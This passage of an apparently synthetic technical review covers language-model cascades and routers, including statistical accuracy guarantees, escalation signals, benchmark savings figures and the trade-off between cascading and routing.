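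Escalated records count as correct because the large model's answer is the standard. The cheap model's accuracy on the records it answers can therefore be lower than the overall target. If the target is 90% and the cheap model answers 500 of 1,000 records, all 100 permitted disagreements can fall among those 500, so it needs to agree with the large model on only 80% of them.

The table shows the share of large-model calls that BARGAIN avoided at a 90% target with δ at 10%, compared with SUPG, an earlier method from 2020. The first four tasks used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the others used older neural networks. Labels obtained for calibration count as calls.

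| Task | Share of positives | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 24.4% | 48.0% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 22% | 1.5% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 4.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| OntoNotes (text) | 2% | 73.5% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
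| TACRED (text) | 2% | 80.1% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Night-time street video | 29% | 7.5% | 65.3% | 75.7% |

The paper reports up to 86% more cost reduction than SUPG. With one threshold per class, BARGAIN avoided about 65% of calls on average and SUPG about 35%. On the four language-model tasks, BARGAIN's average was 37%. These figures leave out the cheap model's cost. GPT-4o-mini cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-4o, so including it lowers each saving by nearly 7 percentage points, leaving about 4% on film scripts.

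The largest savings need the most caution because on OntoNotes, ImageNet and TACRED, a program that answered "no" to every record would be right at least 98% of the time and meet the 90% target without calling the large model.

Savings also depend on collection size. The language-model tasks had at most 1,000 records each, so a few hundred calibration labels used up much of the possible saving. In a collection of a million records, 500 labels would be 0.05% of the work. A follow-up, *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026), also lets cheap stages answer a simpler question or read only part of a document, and again uses statistical bounds to guarantee accuracy. According to hamel.dev, this reduces costs by a further 48.5% on average compared with BARGAIN-style cascades.

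### Leaving items unanswered

BARGAIN's target is agreement with the large model. Jung and colleagues calibrate against human labels, a harder standard that even the largest model may not meet. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of the chatbot comparisons, so no threshold could make it 85% accurate if it had to judge all of them. Jung and colleagues' cascade runs Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, each with its own confidence threshold, and returns no verdict if none of the three reaches its threshold.

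It met the 85% target by judging only 63.2% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 made 17.5% of those judgements. When the target was raised to 90%, the comparisons it left unjudged were also harder for people. An average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90.2% on the rest.

The cost saving depends on the baseline. To estimate confidence, the cascade prompts each judge five times, asking it to imitate a different human annotator each time. The reported saving of about 40% is relative to prompting GPT-4 five times on every comparison. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as prompting GPT-4 once. A version that prompted each judge once cost 34% less than prompting GPT-4 once, met the target about as reliably and judged 60.9% of the comparisons.

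The last stage can be a person, who handles the items that the models leave. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement and ask how much human review an AI agent needs before a company can rely on it. Their method, READY, finds the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, freezes it and tests it on cases that played no part in the choice. This test requires a second set of labelled cases, but because it covers only one policy, the number of policies tried earlier doesn't affect its validity.

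The trial covered 16 agents and 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Both figures are high for a gain of about three points, since checking 12 or 13% of cases at random would bring average accuracy to 76% if reviewers never erred. The extra review was probably needed because of the margin required to pass the final test, reviewers' own mistakes, and confidence scores that predict the agents' errors poorly.

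### Conformal cascades

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses the size of that set to decide when to escalate. The cascade accepts the answer if the set holds exactly one, and escalates otherwise. The method works only for questions with a limited list of answers, such as multiple choice.

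To calibrate a stage, the operator asks its model each of n labelled questions 16 times. An answer's score is 1 minus its share of the 16 replies, so frequent answers score low. Let α be the permitted chance that the stage's set of candidate answers misses the right one. The threshold q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score among the correct answers to the n questions. With 500 questions and α at 10%, q is the 451st smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores q or less.

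Suppose the 16 replies divide 10, 4, 1 and 1 among answers A to D. The answers' scores are then 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. If q is 0.5, the set contains only A, so the cascade accepts A. If q is 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the cascade escalates the question.

When a stage accepts a single wrong answer, its set has missed the right one, which happens with probability at most α. Adding this up over K stages gives

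P(the cascade accepts a single answer and it is wrong) ≤ K × α.

With two stages, the limit is 2α, or 10% when α is 5%. The limit tightens to α if each stage's sets are as reliable on the questions that stage accepts as on questions in general. Dou and colleagues assume this but do not prove it. They tested two-stage cascades from four model families on 18 benchmarks, for 72 combinations in total. At α = 10%, the share of sets that omitted the right answer was sometimes above α but reached at most 13.8%, below the 20% limit.

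This limit applies to all questions together, so if the first stage accepts 20% of them and α is 10%, half of the accepted answers could be wrong. It also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 200 questions per sample, the minimum that Dou and colleagues recommend, the true miss rate typically varies by about two points between samples.

The last stage also has to answer when its set holds several candidates, and no error limit covers those answers. Dou and colleagues call this case rare, but their results suggest it is not rare on hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the Llama cascade got at most 35.3% of questions right at any setting. Yet the guarantee held at α = 10%, where the cascade's sets always contained the right answer. At least 64% of the questions must therefore have ended with several answers still in the set.

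The expected cost of two stages is

c₁ + c₂ × P(the first set does not hold exactly one answer),

which is the cost equation with the escalation rate written out. The experiments set c₂ at 2.7 times c₁. If the first stage accepts 80% of questions, the average cost is 1.54 units, 43% less than always using the larger model. The break-even acceptance rate is 37%, and at α = 10% only 31 of the 72 combinations exceeded it. The small Llama model settled 95.6% of questions on a reading test, 31.3% on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and none on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU the cascade cost 2.86 units against 2.70 for the larger model alone, and gained 0.3 points of accuracy. The baseline also asks every question 16 times. Sixteen small-model calls cost about as much as six large ones, so an operator who would otherwise ask the larger model once would pay about six times as much before escalating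 anything.

Compared with simpler rules based on agreement among the replies, the conformal cascade was more accurate in 49 combinations, by up to 4.6 points, and less accurate in 17, by up to 4.5. Dou and colleagues used the test results to choose the best settings, from 15 for their method and 12 for the simpler rules, whereas an operator would have to choose settings without seeing such results.

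### When new items differ from the sample

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration sample. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, at slightly lower coverage. This result is encouraging for a change of chatbot, but no theorem extends it to a change of topic or to users who deliberately alter their requests to get past a filter. Recalibrating regularly with new labels limits the damage from gradual change.

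BARGAIN's guarantee also doesn't account for the large model's mistakes, because it measures accuracy against that model's answers. If the large model is right on 90% of records and the cascade agrees with it on 90%, the cascade could be right on as few as 80%. Calibrating against human labels removes this gap, but each label costs much more.

### Rare targets

A guarantee of average accuracy is nearly useless for a detector of rare events. At a base rate of 0.1%, a system that clears every request is 99.9% accurate and has a recall of zero. The operator needs a guarantee on recall, so the calibration sample must contain targets. A random sample of 500 requests contains none with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. By the earlier calculation, certifying 90% recall at 90% confidence takes at least 22 targets with none missed, which means labelling about 22,000 random requests.

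Missed targets are even harder to find. In the million-item example, the first stage clears 949,100 requests, of which 50 are harmful, or about one in 19,000. A random sample of 500 cleared requests would have less than a 3% chance of including any of the 50.

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, designed SUPG for this problem. They worked with biologists who had nine months of video of flowering bushes, in which fewer than 0.1% of frames showed a hummingbird. Earlier methods were unreliable at reaching a target precision, the share of returned items that are real targets. In more than half of 100 runs that aimed for 90% precision, the actual precision was below 65%.

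SUPG labels high-scoring items more often and corrects for this in the estimate by counting an item with ten times the chance of selection a tenth as much. Sampling in proportion to the score usually did no better than random sampling. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the score worked better. It makes an item scored 0.81 nine times as likely to be chosen as one scored 0.01, instead of 81 times. SUPG also draws some items at random in case the scores are misleading. According to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), the method raises precision at a fixed recall by up to 20 times.

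SUPG's guarantee is exact only for very large samples. Zeighami and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs after relabelling blocks of 100 as positives, including the 100 with the lowest scores. In some cases, SUPG missed its recall target more than 75% of the time, although the allowed failure rate was 10%.

They also prove that favouring high-scoring items when sampling cannot fully solve the problem. If the sample contains no low-scoring items, some of those items could be targets, so a method that guarantees recall on every possible dataset has to flag every low-scoring item. With a base rate of 0.1%, 500 labels and δ at 10%, such a method will have precision close to the base rate at least 51% of the time. In their tests, a strict version of BARGAIN with 400 labels had a precision of 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as flagging every photograph.

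A useful result therefore requires an extra assumption. BARGAIN's recall version can ignore score ranges in which fewer than 2% of records are targets. With that setting, it reached the 90% recall target with a precision of 97.8% on ImageNet and 28.0% on OntoNotes. When the cutoff was raised to 5%, it began to miss the target on OntoNotes. Ignoring those ranges is reasonable for photographs, but people who reword harmful requests to avoid detection are trying to get them into the low-scoring range that BARGAIN ignores. An operator can instead measure recall on a separate collection of known harmful requests, but any guarantee then covers only requests like those in the collection.

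## Benchmark tests of cheap-first language model cascades

Most published savings figures for language model cascades come from replay tests. Researchers record each model's answer and cost on benchmark questions, then calculate the answers and total cost a cascade would have produced under any escalation rule.

### What a replay test can measure

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had a small and a large model each make the same 2,100 grading decisions about students' work. Burleigh then simulated a cascade at every confidence threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. The cascade kept the small model's decision if that model's confidence reached the threshold and otherwise used the large model's.

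Every rule in a replay test uses the same recorded answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule, not from chance variation in the models' answers. Replay also makes exhaustive tests affordable. Bouchard found the best thresholds for every pair, triple, and sequence of four or five from a set of eight models, without any extra model calls.

A replay test fixes several things that vary in use. It uses the prices on the day of the test, so the saving changes if the models' relative prices change, even if every answer stays the same. The benchmark sets the mix of easy and hard questions, which largely determines the escalation rate, and an operator's traffic may be easier or harder. The test also needs answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, found that on one summarisation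 benchmark no signal for when to escalate did much better than escalating at random, partly because the scoring compared each summary with a single reference text.

Researchers report either a saving at equal accuracy or an accuracy gain at equal cost, which can't be compared directly. Accuracy usually rises steeply with the first extra spending and then flattens, so the same cascade can show a large saving but a modest accuracy gain. In the best-known early test, a cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at 2% of its cost, but improved on that accuracy by only about 4% when it cost as much as GPT-4.

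### What the signals cost

Token probabilities are the cheapest escalation signal because they don't require another model call. A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and the cascade can score an answer by the geometric mean of these probabilities or by their minimum. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the minimum is 0.3. Other versions use the gap between the two most likely tokens, or how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. All of these methods need the provider to supply the probabilities. According to Burleigh, Anthropic's interface does not supply them, and OpenAI's does not when a model is reasoning.

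How well these probabilities predict correctness varies by task. In Bouchard's two-model cascades, the signals that estimate whether the cheap model is correct had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80, and most of those signals were built from token probabilities. On synthetic arithmetic, Pishehvar and colleagues measured AUROCs below 0.5 four times, which means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

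A cascade can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This adds a few tokens to the answer and works with any provider. Early results were poor. Burleigh cites AUROCs of 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4. Newer models do better, but the number they give depends on how they are asked for it. For this reason, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against escalating on stated confidence alone.

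In the same paper, agreement among repeated samples from one model separated reliable answers from unreliable ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, but it took about ten times the computation. It can therefore be worthwhile only when the expensive model costs many times more than the cheap one. Results were mixed in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. With so few questions, both differences could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, every signal was weak, and the model gave a readable confidence figure on only 3 of 50 problems.

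The last common signal is a trained predictor, a small classifier that uses the question and the cheap model's answer to estimate whether the answer is right. It costs almost nothing to run, and the main expense is the labelled examples, which an operator needs for each task and probably again whenever the cheap model changes.

Pishehvar and colleagues point out that earlier cascade studies never compared their escalation signals with a predictor given only the question. If that predictor does equally well, the cheap model's answer adds no information about when to escalate, and the operator could choose a model before running either one.

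### FrugalGPT

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early test on commercial language models, used a trained predictor and chose among 12 models from five providers at March 2023 prices. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens, 150 times as much as the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

The predictor was DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any of the 12 language models tested, trained on labelled examples to score answers between 0 and 1. A search procedure picked three models, their order and the score thresholds between them to get the highest accuracy within a budget. One task was to classify news headlines by whether they reported gold prices going up, going down, staying flat or none of these. With the budget set at a fifth of GPT-4's cost, the search produced a chain that started with GPT-J and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise, the chain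 tried AI21's J1-Large and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the rest. This chain cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also measured how little a cascade could spend while still matching the most accurate single model:

| Task | Most accurate single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold price headlines | GPT-4 | $33.10 | $0.60 | 98.3% |
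| Whether a legal sentence overrules a precedent | GPT-4 | $9.70 | $2.60 | 73.3% |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.50 | $29.60 | 59.2% |

The 98% saving reflects the headline task more than the value of escalation. At that cost, the cascade could have sent only about 2% of headlines to GPT-4, so cheap models must have supplied nearly all the answers. They could do this because GPT-4 was not consistently better at the task. On about 6% of headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right. The predictor also had an advantage over GPT-4 because it had learned from labelled headlines, while GPT-4 saw eight examples in its prompt. A small classifier trained to label the headlines directly might have done as well without any language model, but the baselines did not include one. They were all off-the-shelf commercial models.

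The savings also exclude the cost of labelling and training. Chen and colleagues treat this as a one-time expense, which is reasonable for an operator with millions of similar questions but less so for one with a few thousand. They also show a case of wasted escalation, in which the predictor rejected the cheaper models' answers even though every model in the chain gave the same answer.

### Two models or more

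Chen and colleagues used chains of three models and did not test whether two were enough. Bouchard tested this with eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1-8B, at $0.10 per million tokens, to GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million for input and $10 for output in May 2026. The other six were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-oss-20B, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3-70B and MiniMax-M2.7. The five benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA), mathematics (MATH), obscure facts (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

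Bouchard split each benchmark into a calibration half and a test half in 50 ways. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used the calibration half to choose the best single model, the best cascade of at most two models, and so on up to five, then ran these choices unchanged on the test half. Bouchard repeated this for each of nine escalation signals. Five came directly from token probabilities. The other four were trained predictors, two of which predicted whether the cheap model was correct and two the gain from escalating.

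The table gives average results over all budgets, in percentage points, with the range across the nine signals.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of cheapest model | Accuracy of best model | Gain from a second model | Change from allowing a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.4% | 84.3% | 2.3 to 3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 83.0% | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH | 14.5% | 81.8% | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
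| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 38.2% | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9% | 70.0% | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

The accuracy gains from a second model come from comparing systems with the same budget, though they may not spend the same amount. An operator using a single model, with a budget between two models' prices, has to buy the cheaper one and leave money unspent, while an operator using a cascade can spend nearly all of the budget. With one of the token-probability signals, the cascades cost more than the single models, and the difference was 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark.

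This matters most on SimpleQA, which had the largest gains. Averaged over pairs of models, the signals were no better than chance at identifying the questions that escalation would correct, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53. Much of the 8-point gain therefore probably came from spending money that was left over when a single model was used. Sending a random share of questions straight to the expensive model would have produced some of the same gain. On TriviaQA the AUROCs were mostly between 0.73 and 0.79, so more of the gain there can be credited to the signals.

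Training a predictor brought no consistent benefit over plain token probabilities. The predictor most like FrugalGPT's, which estimates correctness from the text of the question and answer, gave the smallest gain or close to it on every benchmark. A predictor that used the same text to estimate the benefit of escalating gave the largest gains on three benchmarks and the smallest on MMLU. Each predictor's training set had only about 500 to 1,000 labelled questions, and more might have helped.

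### Placing several thresholds

A cascade of three or more models has several thresholds, and they compete for one budget. Take the items whose score falls exactly at threshold i. Escalating them changes expected accuracy by Gᵢ, which is the accuracy of whatever answer the later stages would return minus the current model's accuracy on those items. It adds Wᵢ to expected cost, counting every later stage that the items might reach. Bouchard proves that at the best setting

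G₁ / W₁ = G₂ / W₂ = … = λ,

where λ is the accuracy that one more unit of budget would buy. The equation covers thresholds that escalate some of the items reaching them but not all.

Suppose that escalating a borderline item improves accuracy by 6 percentage points at the first threshold, for 2 units of cost, and by 10 points at the second, for 10 units. Escalating five more items at the first threshold adds an expected 0.3 right answers and 10 units of cost. Escalating one fewer at the second saves those 10 units and loses an expected 0.1 right answers. Together, the changes add 0.2 expected right answers at the same total cost. The operator can keep shifting escalations until the accuracy gain per unit of cost is equal at both thresholds.

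Equal ratios don't guarantee the best setting, because worse settings may have them too, but they are a good guide in practice. A search that shifted escalations towards the threshold with the higher ratio came within 0.12 points of exhaustive search on test accuracy in all 20 comparisons.

Even with the best thresholds, longer cascades rarely helped. Allowing three, four or five models failed to improve average test accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons with two-model cascades, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Selection on the calibration half of the questions still often led to longer cascades. On TriviaQA, with one of the token-probability signals, it led to three-model cascades at 89% of budgets, although fewer than 5% of questions reached the third model. Overfitting partly explains the poor test results, since having more thresholds makes it easier to fit chance patterns in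 the calibration sample. The potential gain was also small. When Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, which rules out any loss from overfitting, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

These are averages over budgets, so a longer cascade might do better at one particular budget. The result also concerns cascades that answer questions. The 2001 face detector needed 38 stages because each one removed a share of the non-faces with very little computation, and a language model that answers a question doesn't reduce the next model's work in that way.

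### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Bouchard's explanation for the weak third stage starts from the identity given earlier, which measures how much a signal gains over escalating the same number of items at random. The proof is short. Rank the items from the lowest score to the highest and let r be an item's position, from 0 to 1. A cascade that escalates the lowest-scoring share t will escalate this item whenever t is greater than r. If t takes every value from 0 to 1, that happens 1 − r of the time, compared with half the time under random escalation. The item therefore contributes

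(½ − r) × (change in correctness),

where the change is +1 if only the expensive model is right, −1 if only the cheap model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Averaging over all items and rewriting the result in terms of AUROCs gives the identity.

Escalating questions that both models get wrong gains nothing, but giving those questions low scores still raises a signal's AUROC because the cheap model's answers were wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues found an extreme case in PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. Neither of their models could answer the questions, so escalation could correct almost nothing, and the researchers stopped evaluating signals on that set.

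To measure the effect, Bouchard simulated signals with an AUROC of 0.9, higher than that of any real signal. When the simulated signal reflected only the current model's own errors, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, by between 0.44 and 1.07 points. Bouchard then mixed in a measure of how many of the other seven models got each question wrong, while keeping the AUROC at 0.9. When the signal included as much of this shared difficulty as the construction allowed, the third model's benefit disappeared. The first stage's gain over random escalation fell from 5.7 to 2.0 points on TriviaQA and from 3.9 to −1.1 on MATH. On three of the five benchmarks, the signal did worse than escalating questions at random, despite its AUROC of 0.9.

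An operator can check for this by running both models on a calibration sample and measuring, with AUROC, how well the signal predicts each model's correctness. A large difference between the two AUROCs is a better sign than a high AUROC for the first model.

### Grading students' work

Burleigh tested stated confidence on a task that a company might automate. Khan Academy, an online education organisation, has a chatbot that asks high-school students to explain their mathematical reasoning. The models had to judge whether each conversation met a grading criterion. Three human experts had independently made the same judgements. The small model then had to give the probability, from 0 to 100, that its judgement was correct.

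Burleigh measured agreement with the majority of the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For each model family, Burleigh used the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's, or the most accurate threshold if none did.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
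| Large model | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 3.1 Pro |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Escalation rate | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Cost saved against large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |

The Gemini cascade saved the most money, but its loss of agreement was too large to be explained by chance. Its small model used only three different confidence values, all close to 100, so a threshold could barely separate its decisions. GPT-5.4 nano understated its confidence, so its cascade escalated nearly half of the decisions to stay close to the large model.

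The losses in agreement for Claude and GPT were within the range of chance, but they may not have been zero. Claude's loss could be as large as 0.039, which is more than the 0.026 measured for Gemini. The difference between a cascade that kept its agreement and one that lost it is therefore less clear than the significance tests suggest.

Comparing across model families also changes the ranking. Haiku alone had a kappa of 0.783 and cost $1.64 per thousand decisions. The GPT cascade had a lower kappa, 0.763, and cost about $3.54 by the cost equation, so its 49% saving applies only to operators committed to GPT models. The Gemini cascade failed against its own large model, but it matched Haiku's kappa for about $1.09, the lowest cost in the study for that level of agreement.

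Here too, the same decisions tended to be hard for Haiku, Opus and the human experts. Haiku's stated confidence was lower on decisions that had divided the experts. On the decisions Haiku escalated, Opus reached a kappa of only 0.471, much better than Haiku's 0.211 on the same decisions but far below Opus's usual agreement. Some of these cases probably have no clear answer.

### Judging hallucinations

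More escalation can also lower accuracy. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested cascades that look for five types of error in text written by language models. They used decision models, which pick one of a few fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing an answer. These models cost 0.5% to 10% as much per item as GPT-6 Sol, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

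To see whether a second opinion helped, Liu and colleagues put the most accurate decision model first and escalated its least confident verdicts to weaker ones, rather than ordering the models from cheap to expensive. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty texts and the share of faultless texts that a judge classifies correctly. The cascade figures come from items that were not used to set the escalation rates.

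| Type of error | Best decision model alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol | Best first-stage escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 30% |
| Invents facts | 82.7% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 20% |
| Conflicts with its source | 82.7% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 20% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | 0% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 71.4% | 78.9% | 10% |

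On the first three types, escalating 20% to 30% of items raised accuracy, and escalating many more eventually lowered it. On self-contradictions, escalating any share of items lowered accuracy. Yet confidence predicted the decision models' mistakes equally well for self-contradictions and for contradictions of known facts, with an average AUROC of 0.70 in both cases.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations for the difference. The decision models' mistakes overlapped most on self-contradictions, so a second opinion often repeated the error. The second model was also more than four points weaker than the first on the last two types, but at most about two points weaker on the others.

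Most of the saving in this study comes from the decision models themselves. On conflicts with a source, the best decision model alone matched GPT-6 Sol at less than 1% of the cost. The cascade added about 1.6 points of accuracy but raised the cost to about 1.3% of GPT-6 Sol's.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the more usual order, with JEV, one of the same decision models, as the first stage and GPT-6 as the second. GPT-6 was more accurate only where JEV was unsure. When JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 gave the right verdict on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. Escalating every item below a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have sent 1,106 of 4,850 items (23%) to GPT-6. That threshold gave less protection on a harder benchmark, where JEV was wrong in 6.5% of verdicts above it, compared with 2.1% on another benchmark, though the 6.5% figure rests on only nine errors.

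### Agreement between different small models

Two good summaries or translations of the same text may share few words, so Soiffer and colleagues escalate when small models disagree in meaning. Three small models, usually from different families, each write a full answer. The cascade scores how similar each answer is to the other two, using either word overlap or a small model trained to compare meanings. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise, it runs Llama 3.1-70B.

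They compared this with cascades that use one small model and its token probabilities. Both kinds could use up to 40% of the computation that the 70-billion-parameter model needs to answer everything, and running all three small models counted toward that limit. They scored question answering by the share of correct answers and the other tasks by similarity to a reference text.

| Task | Agreement cascade | Token-probability cascade | Large model alone |
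|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French-to-English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia without a source text (TriviaQA) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The agreement cascade matched or beat the large model on two tasks, came close on summaries and did clearly worse on trivia. Soiffer and colleagues chose the best combination of small models for each task using the same data they used to measure its performance, so a new user can expect slightly worse results. The differences on summaries and translation are small because the small models were already nearly as good as the large one.

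Part of the benefit comes from choosing the best of three answers, not from escalation. A simpler experiment on German-to-French translation isolates the agreement signal and shows that a model too weak to answer well can still help identify another model's unreliable answers. It always used the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran a weaker 0.5-billion-parameter model only to check whether the two agreed. Averaged over escalation rates, the gain over random escalation was about a third larger with this signal than with the best token-probability signal.

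Soiffer and colleagues attribute the trivia result to the short answers, usually one to three tokens. They argue that weak models disagree on these too often for disagreement to mean much. The computation needed to measure disagreement seems to matter more. Averaged over escalation rates, the two kinds of cascade scored almost the same on trivia, 77.2% and 77.4%. But the three small models used there have nearly 19 billion parameters in total. If computation is proportional to size, running them takes about 27% as much computation as running the large model, which leaves enough of the 40% allowance to escalate about 13% of questions. The cascade with one small model could escalate about 29%.

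## Benchmark tests against choosing a model in advance

A cascade runs the cheap model first, then decides whether to use its answer. A router predicts from the request alone which model to call, which avoids the cost of a second answer but leaves the answer's quality unchecked.

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* describes several ways to build a router. HybridLLM predicts how much quality a request would lose on a small model. RouteLLM learns from people's preferences between answers. Other routers sort past requests into groups and send each new request to the model that did best on its group.

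If a router sends a share s of requests to the expensive model, its average cost is (1 − s) × c₁ + s × c₂. A cascade costs c₁ + e × c₂, so it is cheaper when

e < s × (1 − c₁/c₂).

Suppose the router has to send 30% of requests to the expensive model to reach a target accuracy. If the expensive model costs 50 times as much as the cheap one, a cascade that reaches the same accuracy is cheaper than the router when it escalates fewer than 29.4% of requests. At a cost ratio of 2, it has to escalate fewer than 15%. When the cheap model costs far less than the expensive one, the cheap answers that the cascade discards add little to the total cost, so the better design is whichever more accurately identifies the requests that need the expensive model.

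### One score for both designs

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, describe both designs with one formula. For each request, model i gets the score

estimated quality qᵢ − λ × estimated cost cᵢ,

where λ is the price of a unit of cost. The router calls the model with the highest score. Raising λ pushes requests towards cheaper models, and the operator sets it so that the average cost fits the budget.

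In a cascade, the system can stop, run the next model, run the next two, and so on. The cost of each option is the sum of its models' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer among them. After each answer, the system revises its estimates and scores the options again. Cascading therefore depends mainly on estimates made after a call, whereas routing depends entirely on estimates made before any call. The usual confidence threshold is a special case in which the estimates for later models are the same for every request.

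Dekoninck and colleagues also propose cascade routing, which has no fixed order. Any model can go first, and after each answer the system can stop or call any model it hasn't used. With 11 models, there are about 2,000 combinations to score. To shorten the search, if a model lowers a combination's score, the method skips every larger combination that contains all the same models.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit, a large one costs 5, and λ is 0.05. For an algebra question, the small model has an estimated 60% chance of being right and the large model 90%. Their scores are 0.55 and 0.65, so a router calls the large model.

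Now suppose the small model's answer is informative. In 60% of cases it raises the estimated chance that the small model is right from 60% to 90%, and in the other 40% it lowers it to 15%. A cascade stops in the first case and escalates in the second. It is right 90% of the time, like the router, but costs 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 units instead of 5, for a score of 0.75. If the answer is uninformative, the estimate stays at 60% and escalating is still worthwhile, so the cascade spends 6 units on every question, one of them wasted, and its score drops to 0.60. It would waste nearly as much on a question that the small model had only a 10% chance of getting right, which a router would send straight to the large model.

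The best policy here is to start with the small model on the algebra question and the large one on the harder question. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that cascade routing is optimal, but their proof assumes that later answers won't change the current estimates. In the example, their formula counts the full cost of both models, 6 units, for the small-then-large option, although the large model would run only 40% of the time. With λ at 0.05, cascade routing would therefore start with the large model even on the algebra question. Tuning a separate λ for each step can correct this. With λ at 0.08 for the first step, the small model scores 0.52 on the algebra question against 0.50 for the large one, and the harder question still goes straight to the large model.

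### How good the estimates have to be

Dekoninck and colleagues first tested the designs on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models to questions from seven benchmarks. They simulated quality estimates by adding random noise to each answer's true quality, with half as much noise in estimates made after calling a model as in those made before. They measured the area under the curve of quality against budget, which is roughly the average accuracy over all budgets from the cheapest model's cost to the most expensive model's.

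The table gives this area, in percent, for all 11 models. The AUROCs are for the noisy signals, calculated for answers that are either right or wrong. The random mix splits requests between models regardless of the requests' content.

| Noise | AUROC before call | AUROC after call | Random mix | Routing | Threshold cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.88 | 0.99 | 70.5 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
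| Medium | 0.67 | 0.81 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.72 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.2 |

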